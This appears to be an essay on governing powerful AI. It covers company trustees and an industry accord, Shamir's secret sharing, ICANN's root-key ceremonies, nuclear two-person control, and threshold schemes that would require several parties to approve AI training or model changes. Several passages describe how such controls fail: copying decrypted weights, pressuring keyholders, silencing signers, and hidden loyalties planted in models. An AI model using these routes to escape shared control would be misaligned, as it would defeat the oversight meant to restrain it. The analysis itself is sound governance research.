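Mark Zuckerberg explained afterwards that this committee would be each company's own board. Görgen's main criticism is that no public authority receives the auditors' reports or can impose a penalty. The Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, said that companies breaking the agreement would face "consequences", but did not say what they would be. Trump said the Justice Department and the FBI would handle any regulatory issues, and suggested a ten-person committee to oversee the industry, without saying who would be on it or what powers it would have.

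Görgen is right that this leaves the public out, but the auditors could still help trustees. OpenAI's committee needs information that hasn't passed through OpenAI's managers. Anthropic's safety and risk committee consists of Narasimhan and Liddell, both chosen by the trust, and they would see the evidence first if the reports went to them. At Meta, by contrast, the auditor would report to a board that Zuckerberg can replace, since he controls most of the shareholders' votes. The same audit is more useful in a company where someone other than the chief executive chooses the directors, but only if the directors act on it.

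Public authorities can also investigate companies without the accord, as the Federal Trade Commission had been doing for weeks before the signing. Austin thinks the accord seems to give the companies permission to meet and set safety standards together, which antitrust law might otherwise forbid. She warns that the administration could still use antitrust law against any coordination it dislikes, including an agreement to slow down. So if trustees concluded that their company should pause, but only if its rivals did too, they might be asking it to take a legal risk.

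OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are setting up an industry body, provisionally called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, that would write the rules for reporting incidents. It is due to launch by early 2027. After the Australian intrusion, OpenAI published its own reporting protocol and a list of incidents, but left the intrusion off the list. Rules that companies write for themselves may have the same kind of gap. It isn't yet clear whether the new body would be part of the accord or separate from it.

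### What the powers have been worth

OpenAI's nonprofit used its power to fire the chief executive, but he returned five days later. The restructuring has given the foundation clearer rights, but employees could still threaten to leave, and Microsoft remains one of the company's main suppliers of computing power. The foundation's directors would be in a stronger position today only if they had prepared for employees threatening to leave, for example by winning the support of enough senior engineers before they acted.

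The attorneys general achieved more because OpenAI wanted to finish a deal worth billions of dollars, and a lawsuit from Delaware or California could have delayed or stopped it. Jennings and Bonta used that leverage to keep the nonprofit in control and to put the safety committee's authority in writing. They lost most of that leverage once the deal closed. They now have meetings, notices and the right to go to court, which are useful against a slow change in OpenAI's structure but much less useful against a model due for release within days.

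Anthropic's trustees have used their power to choose directors, though slowly. The best case for their influence on a safety decision is the delay of Claude Mythos, a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted it to selected partners. In June it released a model of the same class with extra safeguards, but it still hasn't made the original generally available. Gadinis told NPR that agreement between the trust and the founders helped make the delay possible, but that they felt they were "leading the pack" at the time.

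The delay was a real sacrifice because it cost Anthropic revenue. But Amodei and the other founders wanted it too, and trustees matter most when the people running the company want something else. On the day of the listing, Amodei promised that Anthropic would take "as long as is necessary" to be confident its systems were safe, and would not bend to business or political pressure. The trustees will have little to do if he keeps that promise. But if a rival pulls ahead and he breaks it, they could replace the directors who support him, provided they had filled their seats in time and the founders and employees hadn't already voted to abolish the trust.

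## Dividing the keys among several holders

OpenAI's directors couldn't act alone in November 2023, because Microsoft had the chips and the employees had the know-how. Nobody had planned that division of control, but engineers can create one deliberately through threshold control, which requires at least k of n key holders to consent to an action. For example, if any three of five key holders can open a safe, one dishonest holder can't rob it alone, and the others can still open it if one falls ill.

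### A secret on a line

Mechanical locks are a poor way to divide access among several people. In *How to Share a Secret* (1979), the cryptographer Adi Shamir gives the example of eleven scientists who want to lock their papers in a cabinet that any six of them can open but no five can. The cabinet needs a separate padlock for each possible group of five, which nobody in that group can open. There are 462 such groups, so the cabinet needs 462 padlocks, and each scientist has to carry 252 keys.

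Shamir used geometry instead. Suppose the code for the padlock on the village pump house is 7, and the founder of the trust wants any two of her three trustees to be able to work it out. She draws a straight line that starts at height 7 and rises by 3 with every step to the right. The line is at height 10 after one step, 13 after two and 16 after three. She gives each trustee one of these points and burns the drawing.

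Any two trustees can draw the line through their points and follow it back to the start, where they find the 7. One trustee alone can't, because a line through a single point could start at any height.

A three-of-five scheme would use a parabola, because it takes three points to determine one. In general, if k shares are needed, the secret is the value at zero of a random polynomial of degree k − 1, which any k points determine. Real systems replace ordinary arithmetic with remainders after division by a large prime number, so that someone with only k − 1 shares learns nothing about the secret, however powerful their computer is.

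The founder can issue new shares without changing the code by drawing a new random line from the same starting height. A thief who steals one old share and one new one has points from two different lines and can't work out the code from them. But two old shares still reveal the code, so if two trustees retire and keep theirs, the founder has to change it.

The scheme is weakest when the holders combine their shares, because whoever or whatever combines them then has the whole secret. Shamir imagined a machine for signing company cheques that reads three executives' cards, rebuilds the signing key, signs the cheque and destroys the key. A dishonest executive would need two accomplices, but everyone would have to trust the machine.

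### The internet's root key

When someone types a web address, their computer looks it up in the domain name system, which works like a telephone directory. Digital signatures let the computer check that nobody has forged the answer. The operators of each level sign the keys of the level below, and the chain starts with a single root key at the top. Anyone who could use the root key secretly could make forged entries look genuine.

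IANA, the part of the nonprofit ICANN that manages the root key, keeps it in sealed devices at two American sites, in Virginia and California. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) requires three of seven officers to take part before a device will use the key. The officers must come from separate organisations with no ties to ICANN or to Verisign, the company that helps to run the root. Another seven people hold shares of a recovery key, and any five of them can rebuild it after a disaster. Each must prove once a year that they still have their share. The PIN for the officers' smartcards is always 11223344, so the protection comes from requiring several people to be present.

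Each site has its own seven officers. IANA's *Trusted Community Representatives* shows that no two officers at the same site come from the same country. The officers at one site come from Australia, Chile, the Czech Republic, Sri Lanka, Sweden, the United States and Zimbabwe.

Officers usually meet four times a year to sign the working keys for the next three months, at events IANA calls key ceremonies. One officer explains in APNIC's *Signing the root in public* (2025) that outsiders attend as witnesses so that the public can trust the result. If anyone tampers with a device that holds a key, the device can destroy the key.

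The system came close to failing twice in 2020. IANA's *Root Key Signing Key ceremony postponed* (2020) reports that staff found a fault in a safe's security mechanism in February, the day before a ceremony. A locksmith had to drill the safe open, which took two days instead of a few hours, according to APNIC's *Drilling for the KSK* (2020), another first-hand account. Slides by ICANN (2020) record that the organisers worried about losing their quorum when officers had to fly home. The ceremony took place four days late.

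Then the pandemic stopped the officers from travelling. ICANN's board saw a "high risk of widespread outages" if too few people could meet (Murphy, 2020, *Coronavirus could cause “high risk of widespread outages”, ICANN says*). IANA considered using three officers' credentials in their absence, either by having them send their keys or by drilling open their deposit boxes. Sergey Myasoedov (2020) replied on a mailing list that this would "shatter confidence" in the system.

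ICANN chose the less drastic option, in which four officers sent their credentials to four people in Los Angeles (Davies, 2020, *Update on KSK Ceremony 41*). ICANN's *Conducting a Key Signing Ceremony in the Face of COVID-19* (2020) says the four recipients were ICANN staff. Only seven people entered the site, while the officers took part online and anyone could watch. The participants produced nine months of signatures instead of three so that nobody would have to meet again that year.

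So for one day ICANN's staff had what they needed to use the root key, a situation the officers exist to prevent. The staff used the key properly and in public. But an organisation that owns the building and can call a locksmith can probably override the officers if it is willing to do so openly, so the officers mainly make it hard to use the key in secret.

IANA doesn't have to act quickly, since it only has to be able to hold a ceremony at 30 days' notice. Replacing the key takes years. Staff generated the current one in April 2024 and switched to it on 11 October 2026. According to a notice from Japan's domain registry (JPRS, *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表*, 2026), the switch went as planned, though ICANN was still looking into reports of trouble on some systems. The previous replacement, in 2018, came a year late because engineers saw confusing data and decided to wait (Wessels and Arends,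 *The 2024-2026 Root Zone KSK Rollover*, 2026).

### Nuclear weapons

The U.S. Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapon Use Control* (1996) sets two aims: to allow authorised use of nuclear weapons and to "prevent or delay" unauthorised use. U.S. Air Force doctrine describes two of the methods. Permissive action links are locks that stop anyone from arming or firing a weapon until someone enters the right code. Under the two-person concept, nobody handles a weapon or its codes alone, so an officer who goes mad or changes sides needs an accomplice.

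These measures don't restrain the president. A Brookings reference sheet (2020) describes an American nuclear launch order. The president meets military commanders and advisers, decides, and proves his identity with codes he carries. The defence secretary or another official then verifies that the order came from him, and the military carries it out. Nobody in this chain has to agree that the order is wise. President and the Bomb's *Presidential unilateral nuclear use authority under Truman* explains that no one else has a formal veto. The Nautilus Institute's *NC3 Decision Making* finds that nearly every nuclear-armed state leaves the decision to one head of state.

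Two-person control requires two people to carry out an order, but one person can still give it. It protects a country from a rogue lieutenant much better than from a rogue president. Officers might still refuse to obey the president, but that check depends on there being human officers.

### How many holders should have to agree?

Suppose five people hold the keys to a powerful AI. Each has a 10 per cent chance of helping to misuse it and, separately, a 10 per cent chance of being unavailable when the others need the AI for something legitimate. These numbers are invented, and each person's chances are independent of everyone else's.

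If any one holder can act alone, the AI is safe only if all five are honest. The chance of that is 0.9⁵, or about 59 per cent, so misuse is possible about 41 per cent of the time. If all five must agree, misuse is almost impossible, but there is a 41 per cent chance that at least one is missing and the others can't act.

If three of the five must agree, misuse needs at least three dishonest holders. The chance of exactly three, four or five adds up to:

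10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.0086

That is about 0.9 per cent. The chance that at least three are unavailable is the same.

| Holders who must agree | Chance that misuse is possible | Chance that legitimate use is blocked |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 41% | 0.001% |
| 2 of 5 | 8% | 0.05% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.05% | 8% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.001% | 41% |

Requiring three of five keyholders to agree is best only if approving a harmful action is as bad as blocking a needed one. Four might reasonably have to agree before letting an AI design a new virus, since a delay would do little harm. Two might be enough to switch off a system that is attacking a hospital.

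One person might instead appoint all five holders, with a 10 per cent chance that this person is corrupt and picks five accomplices. Misuse is then possible whenever the appointer is corrupt and 0.9 per cent of the time otherwise, or about 10.8 per cent overall. Requiring all five to agree hardly helps, because misuse would still be possible at least 10 per cent of the time, and legitimate use would fail 41 per cent of the time.

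If five separate appointers choose one holder each, and each appointer has the same independent chance of being corrupt, misuse is possible about 5 per cent of the time. This is less than half the risk with a single appointer, but still well above 0.9 per cent, because each holder may be dishonest independently or because a corrupt appointer chose them. No appointer should be able to fill enough seats to reach the threshold, so in a three-of-five scheme each should fill at most two. Letting holders choose their own successors also breaks this rule, since a dishonest majority could fill every later vacancy.

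The root key's officers are only partly independent in this sense. They work for different organisations in different countries, but they come from volunteers whom IANA invites to apply.

### Joint consent for AI

The most direct use of threshold control in AI would be to share what *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) calls the "start switch" for large training runs. Chips would begin a run only after every required party had approved it with a cryptographic signature. These parties might be regulators, independent auditors or an international body. The paper compares this with the locks on nuclear weapons, and calls the idea speculative and possibly justified only in extreme scenarios.

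Signers would need to know what they were approving, but the developer would want to keep its methods secret. Zero-knowledge proofs might help, because they let the developer prove a claim, such as that a run stays below an agreed size, without revealing anything else.

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements. In four of them, an authority would approve training in advance, but this isn't joint control if one person runs the authority. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes another design, in which chips would need licences approved by all or most of a chosen group of governments.

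Joint consent could also cover changes to an existing model. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests restricting chips to models that an international authority has approved. If several holders had to sign each new version, a company's leader couldn't quietly replace a law-abiding model with one loyal to him. The holders might still approve such a model if they failed to detect its loyalty to him. They would then have confirmed where the model came from without knowing whether it was safe.

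A stricter approach would require several parties to take part every time anyone ran the model. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) calls this "shared model governance" and describes several ways to do it, including splitting the weights so that each party has only part of the model, and computing on encrypted data so that no party sees the whole. Encrypted computation is still far too slow for the largest models. Splitting works only if the missing part is hard to replace, since a party might be able to train a substitute that behaves the same way and then run the model alone.

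*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) imagines two AI institutes, Alpha and Beta, that worry about each other's risk-taking. Each gives the other some control over how it uses its technology. This could make a race less dangerous, because neither institute could rush ahead in secret. But ARCHES warns that the partners may shut the system down so often that it isn't worth sharing. Commercial rivals would have an extra reason to do so, since each gains when the other is delayed.

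Giving several institutions access, as Davidson and colleagues recommend, is a different kind of sharing. If a parliament, a court and a regulator each have their own copy of a strong model, none needs the others' consent to use it, as in the first row of the table. This works well for checking a budget or searching another system for hidden loyalties, where one institution's absence shouldn't stop the rest, but it would be terrible for designing weapons. The two kinds of sharing can be combined, with wide access for inspection and joint consent for dangerous uses and for changes to the model. Together they would address all three dangers that Davidson and colleagues describe: AI loyal to one leader, hidden loyalties and exclusive access.

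### What exists in 2026

Ansari's review, dated April 2026, found no prototype for joint control of training runs and rated the idea "speculative", the lowest of four grades. It also lists basic open questions, such as who chooses the signers and what happens if one doesn't respond. If silence counts as consent, a plotter only has to keep the other signers from answering, but if it counts as refusal, anyone who can disable enough signers can block the system.

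Some of the technology needed to divide the keys already exists. Nvidia's H100 chip has secret keys built in at the factory, and outsiders can verify that it is running approved software. But the sealed mode that would protect a shared computation didn't yet work across many chips, and the largest training runs use thousands. Intel has sold processors with features that customers unlock by buying a licence, which suggests that licensed chips can be practical. Licences that expire unless several governments renew them would need more work.

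Ansari cites an estimate that such controls would take 18 months to four years to develop on chips, and that the new chips would take another four years to become widespread. Even if the leading chip firms had started in April 2026, the controls wouldn't be common until late 2031 at the earliest, which may be too late given how fast AI is improving.

A cruder version is available now. Cloud companies can refuse to serve a customer, and OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their chips, so a large training run already needs the cooperation of at least two companies. These companies aren't very independent of each other, since Microsoft, for example, owns part of OpenAI. A law could also require a regulator's signature, and data centre staff could enforce it without new hardware. The staff could also ignore the law, but somebody would first have to persuade them to do so or replace them.

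### Copies, pressure and speed

Divided keys protect a model only while it stays on machines that require them. A developer can encrypt the weights and split the key among five people, but the chips need decrypted weights to run the model. Anyone who copies the decrypted weights can run the model without the five holders, and nobody needs permission to run a model whose weights are public.

Koopmanschap and Barten note that satellites reliably find data centres that use more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s, but might miss smaller ones. They also calculate that hundreds of thousands to millions of AI chips have no known owner. If dangerous AI comes to need fewer chips, they expect the search for hidden chips to fail before any other part of an agreement does. This is a good reason to start tracking new chips early, while only a few firms make them.

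Five holders can be no safer than one if they are all exposed to the same pressure. They may all live in a country whose government can arrest them, depend on the same employer, or rely on the same AI system for advice. Legal penalties can deter each of them from colluding, but only where a court still has power over whoever pressured them. Spreading holders and machines across several countries helps, but it also creates resentment. Ansari thinks many states will refuse chips that someone abroad can disable, and notes that nobody has designed in detail a system that would require several independent governments to agree before disabling them.

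Finally, an AI may act within seconds, while five people in different time zones may need hours to join a call. The holders could approve some responses in advance, as ICANN did when it made nine months of signatures. Whoever keeps these approvals then has power that the holders no longer supervise, so the approvals should be narrow and expire soon. Approving a short pause in advance is fairly safe, because the holders can meet and reverse it. Deciding in advance when to release a stronger AI against an attacker is much harder, since a false alarm could start a war. Governments with nuclear weapons faced a similar choice between speed and shared consent, and nearly all left the decision to one person.
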